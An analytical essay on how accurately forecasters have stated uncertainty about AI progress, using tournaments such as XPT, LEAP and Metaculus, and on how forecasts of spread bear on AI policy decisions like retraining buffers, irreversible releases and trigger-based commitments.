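Opinion changes slowly, so over short periods it is easier to predict than AI's actual impact. A 2025 prediction that the experts' average forecast for AI's impact level in 2040 would stay at 7.86 would have been off by 0.20 nine months later. The experts' own uncertainty about the actual level is several times as large. But predicting no change is the baseline for a coherent panel, so the small error doesn't demonstrate skill.

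Forecasters can also predict each other's opinions accurately while making large errors about events. Reciprocal scoring gives them no reason to avoid an error that the other team shares. In the Covid-19 study, conducted in the summer of 2020, the two teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83, so each team would have been good at predicting the other's. Yet their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, when the actual figure was almost 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, and the toll had reached 317,000 by the end of September.

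Predictions of LEAP's 2030 vote are less exposed to this problem than predictions of what another group thinks today, because the voters will have seen what happened. They may still interpret it differently, and the panel's members may change. titotal suggests asking experts how likely they think each scenario is and, separately, how they expect the panel to vote. Readers could then use the probabilities now, and researchers could score the predicted votes in 2030.

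## How well past forecasts of AI stated their own uncertainty

Enough questions about AI have now resolved to compare forecasters' stated uncertainty with what happened. Good ranges contain the outcome as often as the forecaster claims, and they are wider on questions where the errors turn out to be larger. Published results usually give only the probability that forecasters had put on the actual outcome. This is enough to work out how often the ranges contained the outcome for a few questions, but checking whether wider ranges went with larger errors also requires the widths of the ranges.

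### Four AI questions from 2022

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 that have resolved. Three asked how well AI would score on fixed sets of test problems, or benchmarks, called MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). Another asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. AI did better than most participants expected on all four questions.

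| Question | Probability superforecasters gave the outcome | Probability domain experts gave the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one, the figures also show whether each outcome fell within the forecasters' ranges. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance above it, so any outcome with a figure below 10% fell above the range. Three of the four outcomes fell above the superforecasters' 80% ranges and one fell above the experts', while the rest fell inside. The superforecasters' 50% ranges contained none of the outcomes, while the experts' contained the QuALITY result and had the MMLU result exactly on the edge.

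Four questions are a small sample, but the sizes of the misses are more informative than the number of questions. For a calibrated forecaster, each figure in the table is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or lower, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or lower, as the experts did, about once in 25. But better language models raised all four results together. If a single common shock had decided all four, they would amount to one observation, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The evidence of overconfidence about AI is therefore fairly strong for the superforecasters but weak for the experts.

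Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. A forecast range might therefore be better centred on a trend line than on an individual's judgement, with its width based on past errors, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs.

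By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The Institute's summary gives no ranges for these questions, so coverage can't be calculated from it.

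### Two earlier contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks. They expected about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%, roughly their forecast for 2025. Progress was also faster than they forecast on MMLU, but slower on making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering. The persuasion tournament ran from June to October 2022, so its participants could have learned of the MATH result before they finished, but most still forecast too low.

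Metaculus ran a larger contest, with 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, calculated where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile, for the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. A calibrated forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles, and Prieto found no significant departure from this for the questions as a whole. But benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers were lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly lower than forecast, but the difference could be due to chance.

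The forecasts looked well calibrated overall because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the benchmark forecasts alone were badly calibrated. Prieto also doubted that some of the other measures were informative about AI. The supercomputer rankings, for example, mostly cover machines that run scientific simulations.

The test on the pooled questions was also too weak to rule out narrow ranges. With 69 questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Prieto used rejects calibration only if the share of outcomes below some percentile is off by about 16 points. Prieto reports that when a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If half of the forecasts were too high, more than 25% of outcomes fell below the 10th percentile instead of 10%, and a gap of 15 points would pass the test.

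Prieto scored each forecast on a logarithmic scale, where zero is the score for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts scored below zero, which is worse than admitting complete ignorance. Scores were no worse for forecasts made two years ahead than for those made less than a year ahead, and no better on questions that attracted more forecasters.

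In a smaller series of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, the 23 resolved yes/no forecasts were if anything underconfident. Prieto's central estimate implies that a forecast of 70% should have been about 85%, but the margin of error is wide enough to include perfect calibration.

### A Millennium Prize problem within a year

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025, on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, the top quarter gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave 95% or more and the bottom tenth 10% or less.

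OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents an AI-generated solution to one of the six open Millennium Prize Problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the problems. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), and independent mathematicians checked it the next day with several programs.

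LEAP's question has not formally resolved, however. Under the criteria Murphy and colleagues published, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must credibly report either that AI found a solution or that the people who found it testify to substantial help from AI. For the help to count as substantial, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without it. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge credits the discovery to "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

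The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the fluid problem as apparently settled. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but defended an unhurried evaluation that waits for human understanding of the proof. Since the earliest date in LEAP's question is the end of 2027, a "yes" on all three dates looks very likely. The median forecasts would then score as follows:

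| Deadline | Median probability | Squared error if the answer is yes | Squared error the forecast implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The last column is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes/no outcome. The error for 2027 is nine times what the forecast implied. But the same event determines the outcome in all three rows, so they amount to one surprise, and a calibrated forecaster who says 10% will be surprised this way one time in ten.

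The median 10th percentile is the end of 2027, so an 80% range would have begun then, more than a year after both proofs. If the 10% was spread evenly over the 27 months to that date, the median expert gave about a 4% chance of a solution by 8 September 2026.

Some of the low probabilities came from misreading the question. Many experts with low forecasts thought "yes" was almost impossible by 2027 or 2030 because at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize, but the criteria require only a report of a solution. Others doubted that current AI could produce new mathematical ideas. Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date and the problem, though a different company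 published the proof.

Even people close to the work were surprised. OpenAI set its model to work on all six problems on 1 September, and Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

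That comparison is too harsh. A forecast with a median nine years away and the same chance every year gives any particular week a chance of about 0.15%, so the last forecast before the proof would have looked badly wrong whenever the proof arrived. LEAP's forecasts are a fairer test because the panel made them on a date unrelated to the event.

Forecasters' past accuracy wouldn't have helped readers decide which of them to believe. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some members of the public. On the Millennium Prize question, those with worse scores tended to expect faster progress, though the correlation was weak. In 2022, too, the superforecasters were less accurate about AI than the domain experts.

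### Five coding problems out of fifteen

LEAP's fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecasts for the best score were 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030. The question counts the best score so far, so the answer for 2026 can't be lower than 33%.

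A reader noted in a comment on the Institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the best models had solved one each. The forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If a model has an independent 14% chance of solving each problem, its score has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and it will solve five or more about 5% of the time by luck.

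Luck matters more when the question counts only the best model. If ten such models each tried the problems, and their luck was independent, the chance that at least one would solve five is 39%. A sensible range for the best score would have been wide and extended much further above the central forecast than below it. The same applies to any question about a record, since a record can only rise. Forecasters who extend a trend and put an equal margin on each side will tend to miss in the same direction.

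### A wrong centre or a narrow range

Outcomes can fall outside a range because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. For a set of forecasts,

average squared error = bias² + variance of the errors,

where bias is the average error. Suppose a panel makes many forecasts, each a normal distribution centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 5. The outcomes turn out to be centred on 27, also with a standard deviation of 5. The panel has the spread exactly right. But its 90% range runs from 15 − 1.645 × 5 = 6.8 to 23.2, and only 22.5% of the outcomes fall inside it. The average squared error is 12² + 5² = 169, and 85% of that is bias.

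An analyst who saw only the average squared error might set the standard deviation to √169 = 13 and leave the centre at 15. The alternative is to move the range up by 12 and keep its width. The interval score, for which lower is better, shows the difference:

| | 90% range | Outcomes inside | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 6.8 to 23.2 | 22.5% | 105 |
| Widened | −6.4 to 36.4 | 97% | 44 |
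| Moved | 18.8 to 35.2 | 90% | 21 |

Widening the range more than halves the score, and moving the range halves the score again. But the analyst can widen the range without knowing the direction of the next error.

The errors in the 2022 tournament seem to come more from misplaced central forecasts than from ranges that were too narrow. If the forecasts were roughly normal, their probabilities can be used to calculate how many of a group's own standard deviations separated each outcome from its central forecast. For superforecasters, the outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad were 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations better than forecast, an average of 1.4. For experts they were 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.4, an average of 0.75. This average miss, or bias, accounts for about 92% of the superforecasters' average squared error and 75% of the experts'. The outcomes varied around those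 averages by only about half a standard deviation, so the ranges would have been wide enough if the central forecasts had been right.

However, a single common shock, such as unusually fast improvement in language models in those years, would also have made all four outcomes beat the forecasts by similar amounts, even if the forecasters had no lasting bias. Unlike a bias, such a shock may not recur on the next set of questions.

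Benchmark forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's contest, on Metaculus, in the persuasion tournament and in LEAP, which is the best evidence for a lasting bias. These sets count as fewer than four independent observations because they overlap in time and MATH and MMLU appear in at least two of them. But the underestimation continued after forecasters had reason to know about it. The Forecasting Research Institute published its finding on the 2022 benchmarks in September 2025, and the LEAP panel's coding forecasts were too low two or three months later.

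### Using old errors to correct new ranges

Correcting for the average error of the 2022 experts, 0.75 standard deviations, would have improved LEAP's Millennium Prize forecast. Moving the panel's median probabilities that far towards faster progress in September 2025 would have raised the chance by 2027 from 10% to 30%, by 2030 from 20% to 46%, and by 2040 from 60% to 84%. For 2027, the squared error would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.49. This is encouraging, but it is only one event, and the correction was chosen after it happened.

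How far to move a range depends on how many independent observations the past errors count as. Suppose that before seeing the record, an analyst thinks a group's bias could lie in either direction and is typically about one stated standard deviation in size. If the superforecasters' four errors count as four independent observations, the best correction moves the next range by 1.1 standard deviations and makes it 10% wider. If they count as one, it moves the range by 0.7 and makes it 22% wider. The less the analyst trusts the past errors as a guide to direction, the less the range should move and the more it should widen.

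A yes/no forecast has no separate width to adjust, so an analyst can only replace the probability, and a large correction can change it greatly. The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Moving the superforecasters' figure by 1.4 standard deviations would raise it from 1% to 18%, a large increase to base on three benchmarks and an olympiad.

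The correction also shouldn't extend to other subjects. Moving every technology forecast towards faster progress would have worsened the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture, as well as Metaculus forecasts of computing power and research papers. The only resolved forecasts of AI's economic effects cover a few market indicators, and Prieto found that these either slightly overestimated progress or had no bias. Past underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore no reason to raise a forecast of GDP growth.

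Another option is to give more weight to forecasters with good records. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks, so weighting by accuracy would hardly have changed the estimates for 2100.

### Did wider ranges mark the worse misses?

LEAP's Millennium Prize forecasts can't show how well the panel stated its own uncertainty, because the probability given for a yes/no question determines the variance. The panel implied the least uncertainty about 2027, where its error will probably be largest, but this happens whenever an event that forecasters considered unlikely occurs.

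For numerical questions, Prieto's write-up reports where outcomes fell within the forecasts but doesn't check whether wider ranges came with larger errors. The 69 Metaculus questions would be enough for a rough test. In weather forecasting, a perfect ensemble typically has a correlation of 0.36 to 0.53 between spread and error. With 69 independent questions, the typical error in an estimated correlation is about 0.12, so a relationship that strong would probably show up.

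LEAP should eventually provide a better test because its participants give 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the market value per employee at top AI companies would be between $13 million and $21 million in 2026, compared with $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. If the forecasts are well calibrated, half of such ranges should contain the outcome. If only 35% did, detecting the difference would take about 44 independent questions, or roughly eight monthly surveys. It will take longer in practice because AI progress affects many of the answers at once.

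LEAP scores these percentiles with a proper scoring rule, but Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can weaken the incentive to report honest ranges. A forecaster trying to win may do better with a narrow range that is occasionally exactly right. If forecasters did this, the published ranges would understate their uncertainty.

LEAP's coding question is one hint that a forecast may be more likely to be wrong when forecasters disagree. The median expert expected 33% by 2030, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. A reader who took that gap as a sign of uncertainty would have been less surprised by GPT-5.2.

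### Ranges from the options market

Option prices imply a range for an AI company's share price, which can be checked against the actual price every trading day. These ranges are centred close to the current price, so they include almost no forecast of direction. Nearly all their errors come from being too wide or too narrow, which makes them easier to judge than a panel's forecasts of benchmark scores.

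Suppose options on an AI company's shares imply a volatility of 48% a year. With 252 trading days in a year, that is 48/√252 = 3.0% a day, so if returns are normal, the price should move by less than 3.0% on about 68% of days. The premium that option sellers charge tends to make this range too wide. If it is 15% too wide, it will contain about 75% of daily moves. Over a year of daily prices, chance would typically move the observed share by about 3 percentage points, which is just small enough to detect the 7-point difference. With only twelve monthly ranges, the typical error would be 13 points, too large to detect the difference reliably.

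Adding more AI companies helps less than it seems to, because their shares tend to rise and fall together. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%. For a share with a daily volatility of 3.0%, that is more than five standard deviations, which a normal distribution would almost never produce. When measuring coverage, a fall of 17% and a fall of 3.1% each count as one miss out of 252 trading days, whereas the interval score would give the forecast a worse score for the larger fall.

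Even well-calibrated ranges implied by option prices cover only a company's share price, which can swing with interest rates or a rival's new chip while AI's effect on wages and output stays the same. Listed options also rarely run beyond two or three years, so they give no range for the 2030s and 2040s, the period most forecasts of AI's economic effects cover.

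## Which AI strategy decisions a forecast of spread can support

Governments and companies have to plan for the 2030s now, without a well-tested range for AI's effects. Even a rough forecast of spread can improve some of those plans, but others would not benefit from a perfect one, depending on how the gains and losses from each choice change with the outcome.

### When spread changes the best choice

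Suppose a government must decide whether to expand or shrink computer science degrees. If demand for programmers in 2035 is y% above today's, expanding brings a gain of y and shrinking a loss of y. If y averages zero, both choices are worth zero on average, whether its standard deviation is 5 or 50. When the payoff from every choice is a straight-line function of the outcome, only the average matters, so the government needs a forecast of direction rather than spread.

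The spread does show how much it is worth paying to learn y before choosing. With that knowledge, the government would always gain the absolute value of y, which for a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations, or 4 in the narrow case and 40 in the wide one.

For other decisions the costs are lopsided, or a step is hard to undo, and then spread alone can change the best choice:

| Decision | Effect of a wider forecast | What else the planner needs |
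|---|---|---|
| Size of a buffer or reserve | Moves it further from the median | The central forecast, and the costs of having too much and too little |
| Insurance that pays beyond a threshold | Makes a payout likelier | The central forecast and the shape of the tail |
| A step that is hard to undo | Makes waiting more valuable | The cost of delay, and what the delay will reveal |
| Time between reviews of a plan | Shortens it | The cost of a review and of an outdated plan |
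| Choice between opposite policies | None | The direction |

The time between reviews is the simplest case. Suppose the ideal plan drifts at random with a yearly volatility of σ, and an outdated plan costs k times the square of the gap between it and the ideal one. If reviews are T years apart, the squared gap averages σ²T/2. With a cost of c per review, the yearly cost is c/T + kσ²T/2, which is smallest when

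T = √(2c/k)/σ.

Doubling the volatility halves the time between reviews. Fast but steady progress doesn't shorten that time, because a plan can account for a steady trend from the start.

### How many retraining places

AI-focused retraining was the most popular AI policy among the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues. It had 71.8% support, compared with 37.4% for a universal basic income and 13.7% for a job guarantee. Suppose a government must set the number of retraining places before it knows the demand, which it expects to average 100,000.

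The best number of places depends on the costs of providing too many and too few. Karger and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, who found that an American programme for workers displaced by trade raised participants' cumulative earnings by over $18,000. If a place costs $4,500 whether or not anyone fills it, providing one too few costs a worker $18,000 in earnings and saves the government $4,500. The net loss is $13,500, three times the cost of an unused place.

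The government should keep adding places as long as the next one is worth more than it costs. Let F be the probability that demand is no higher than the number of places so far. The next place then goes unused with probability F and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − F, so the government should stop when

3 × (1 − F) = F,

which gives F = 0.75. The best provision is the 75th percentile of demand. For a normal distribution, that is 0.67 standard deviations above the average:

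| Standard deviation of demand | Best number of places | Average loss at that number | Average loss with 100,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 113,000 | $114 million | $144 million |
| 60,000 | 140,000 | $343 million | $431 million |

The losses are relative to having exactly the right number of places. The central forecast is the same in both rows, but the government should provide 27,000 more places when the spread is wide.

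A wider spread doesn't always call for a larger buffer. If an unused place cost three times as much as a missing one, the best provision would be the 25th percentile, which is 87,000 places in the first case and 60,000 in the second. If the two costs were equal, the best provision would be the median, 100,000, whatever the spread.

Mistakes about the spread are also fairly cheap. A government that assumes a standard deviation of 20,000 when it is really 60,000 provides 113,000 places and loses an average of $381 million, 11% more than the minimum. A mistake about the centre costs more. If the standard deviation really is 20,000 but average demand is 128,000, the central forecast is 1.4 standard deviations too low, like the superforecasters' forecasts of AI benchmarks in 2022. Providing 113,000 places then loses an average of $245 million, more than twice the minimum.

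### The value of being able to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty is a reason to avoid irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of staying flexible "quasi-option value". *Metis AI* (2026) explains how Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea in 1994 by treating an irreversible investment as the exercise of a financial option, which uses up the right to decide later. A small expected profit is therefore not enough to justify such an investment.

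Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. It can't take them back once they're published. The release has two possible values to society, which are equally likely and average $4 billion. In a year, tests will show which value is right, but waiting until then would lose a quarter of the benefits.

| Possible values of the release | Release now | Wait, then release only if the value is positive |
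|---|---|---|
| $2 billion or $6 billion | $4 billion | 0.75 × $4 billion = $3 billion |
| −$6 billion or $14 billion | $4 billion | 0.5 × 0.75 × $14 billion = $5.25 billion |

Both rows have the same average value, but the wider spread makes it better to wait. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would be worth $3 billion in both cases, so uncertainty is a reason to delay only if evidence will reduce it.

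The same numbers could describe a licensing law for AI companies that would be hard to repeal once companies, regulators and lawyers had adapted to it. If the law might turn out to be worth −$6 billion or $14 billion, the government should wait a year before passing it. Opponents of a release and opponents of a rule can therefore both appeal to option value, and a forecast of spread doesn't settle the argument. They need to work out which step is harder to undo. If companies could publish dangerous weights while the government waits, the delay also gives up the option of preventing that. A law that expires after two years unless parliament renews it would keep more options open than either a permanent law or no law.

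Waiting is also not always possible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to decide later, a limited loss and a real choice still to make. An AI company in a close race may not have that right, because a rival could take the market in the meantime. Firms adopting AI can run a pilot project, which leaves the main decision for later but, unlike simply waiting, teaches them how the technology works in their own business.

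For AI developers, the best time to pause for safety research depends on how well the research carries over to later models. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge retains a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value when AI capability rises by ΔF. If d = ln 2, it loses half its value with each unit of progress. Research done early protects more of the development path, but later research may be more useful because stronger models can help with it. If knowledge keeps its full value and research is equally productive at every stage, pausing at the start is best.

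*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator overseeing a firm that can scale a technology up but never down. The firm learns about the dangers both by scaling up and as time passes, and it may care less about harm than society does. The regulator can choose among many taxes and caps, and judges each by its worst result across all the ways the firm might learn and a wide class of preferences it might have. A cap that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives has the best worst-case result. Among the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon midway. The regulator doesn't have to predict the firm's behaviour, but it does need an initial probability that the technology is safe, so the case for going slowly still depends on an outcome forecast.

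### Plans that hold up across many futures

When nobody can agree on a probability distribution, planners can look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future they consider plausible. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends this approach, called robust decision making, when forecasts are too unreliable to plan around. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes how analysts use computers to test each strategy over a very large number of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then try to repair it.

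A small example has three plans for AI's effect on jobs and three possible futures, with costs in billions of dollars. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan for that future.

| Plan | AI progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Broad preparation | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
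| Crash programme | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

A planner who wants the lowest worst-case cost chooses the crash programme, which wastes $40 billion if progress stalls. Economists call this approach the max-min rule, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, warns that it is often too conservative. A planner who wants the smallest regret chooses broad preparation.

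The planner can also ask which probabilities would change the decision. If a stall and steady progress are equally likely, broad preparation has the lowest average cost as long as the chance of acceleration is no higher than 40%. Officials who put that chance at 5% and officials who put it at 35% can therefore agree on the plan.

This method needs a range of futures but no probabilities, so its result depends heavily on which futures are included. Leaving acceleration out of the table would cut the regret of doing little from 80 to 30 and make broad preparation look less urgent. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of 15 planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the agency thought it needed.

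To avoid such a bias in their own work on AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes/no features in advance, such as whether the harm was intended, and collected a scenario for every combination. This gave eight scenarios for each of four threats: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and concentration of power. They rated how useful different government capabilities would be in each scenario and compared the rankings under several decision rules. International joint action and the ability to mobilise institutions came near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities that could stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, the ability to mobilise institutions helped in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system helped in 32%.

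If most rules do give the same ranking, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each.

Mengesha and colleagues also describe a failure that a wider forecast would not have prevented. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people could pass on without having symptoms. A forecast of spread describes how far an outcome may fall along a known scale, such as the number of deaths. An accurate range for influenza deaths would not have led officials to plan for Covid-19.

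### An average that describes no likely world

Some people expect advanced AI to raise economic growth to 20% a year or more, while others expect almost no change. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that growth in 2040 will be about 2% and a 30% chance that it will be about 22%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each case. The average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 22 = 8%, and the overall standard deviation is 9.4 points.

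Anyone who received only the average and the standard deviation would probably imagine a bell curve around 8%. The two descriptions give very different probabilities:

| Growth in 2040 | Bell curve with the same average and standard deviation | The forecaster's actual distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Between 6% and 10% | 17% | 1.6% |
| Below −2% | 14% | 1.6% |

The bell curve overstates the probability of growth near 8% by a factor of ten and implies a risk of a slump that the forecaster considers improbable. The standard deviation is correct, but it doesn't show that the forecaster's distribution has two peaks.

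The buffer rule can give the wrong number of places if the planner uses only the average and standard deviation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that 60,000 people will want retraining and a 20% chance, if AI progress is rapid, that 260,000 will. The average is 100,000 again and the standard deviation is 80,000, so the bell-curve formula gives 154,000 places. That is 94,000 too many if progress is not rapid and 106,000 too few if it is, with an average loss of $625 million. The true 75th percentile is 60,000. Providing that many places loses an average of $540 million, and the loss occurs only if progress is rapid.

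Separate forecasts for each scenario make a better plan possible. The government could provide 60,000 places and pay colleges to keep 200,000 more on standby in case AI progress is rapid. If standby costs $900 a place, a fifth of the price of an unused place, the loss is $180 million whether or not progress is rapid. Without the standby places, the average loss is $2.7 billion multiplied by the chance of rapid progress, so they are worth buying if that chance is above 7%.

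The government therefore needs only a rough probability for the scenario. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 an average chance of 14%, and that estimate could be off by almost half without changing the decision. The government can set its buffer for each scenario from the range forecast for that scenario, which the economists made wider for rapid progress. But the standby plan depends on officials noticing that progress is rapid in time to open the places. If they noticed too late in more than two-thirds of cases, the plan would do worse than the 60,000 places alone.

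### Acting when a threshold is crossed

A trigger-based commitment, which AI companies call an if-then commitment, fixes an action in advance and ties it to a measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company doesn't need to forecast when a model will be able to do this, but it does need a reliable test of whether one can.

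These commitments vary a good deal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of twelve published company policies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A company with strict triggers may loosen them if a rival's are weaker. Mengesha and colleagues add that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold.

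Triggers based on official statistics avoid some of these problems. On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced an unemployment benefits bill, one of several recent bills in the US Congress that respond to fears of AI job losses, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Statisticians already publish the rate every month, and nobody has to decide whether AI caused the increase.

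The cost of a promise to pay out if unemployment reaches a set level depends heavily on spread. Suppose a forecast for unemployment in 2030 is a normal distribution centred on 5%. The chance of a rate of 8.5% or more is 1% if the standard deviation is 1.5 points and 12% if it is 3 points. A budget office that knew only the central forecast could not estimate the cost, and a small error in the spread could make its estimate far too high or too low. Any insurance against AI job losses has the same problem, including the scheme in Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

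The US unemployment rate has reached the bill's 8.5% threshold in only four periods since 1948: 1975, the early 1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis, and 2020. If AI raised unemployment from 4% to 7%, millions more people would be out of work and the longer benefits would not start. The rate also leaves out people who stop looking for a job. Under rapid AI progress, the economists in the Karger survey expect labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million jobs. Much of that loss might not appear in the unemployment rate. A trigger could use a more specific measure, such as the one in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), which follows AI-related job losses using unemployment insurance claims, but officials would first have to decide which losses to attribute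 to AI.

Officials can also set a trigger that commits them only to reconsidering a plan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues suggest two such triggers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for the research organisation RAND. One is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. They are wary of triggers that change policy automatically, because AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy much. They think this is because people find thresholds hard to specify in advance and then argue about what crossing them means.

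That record is a reason for caution about voluntary triggers, but not about laws that start payments automatically, since none of those milestones had a payment attached. An automatic trigger can misfire, however, while one that starts a review leaves officials free to do nothing.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. According to METR measurements reported in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, a government that acted when models reached 12 hours would have about eight months before they reached 80 hours, or two working weeks. That is enough time to open standby places but probably not to pass a law and build a retraining system. Similarly, Sarma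 and colleagues would let economic policies respond to observed job losses but would prepare the funding and administrative systems years in advance.

### Ranges in current AI strategies

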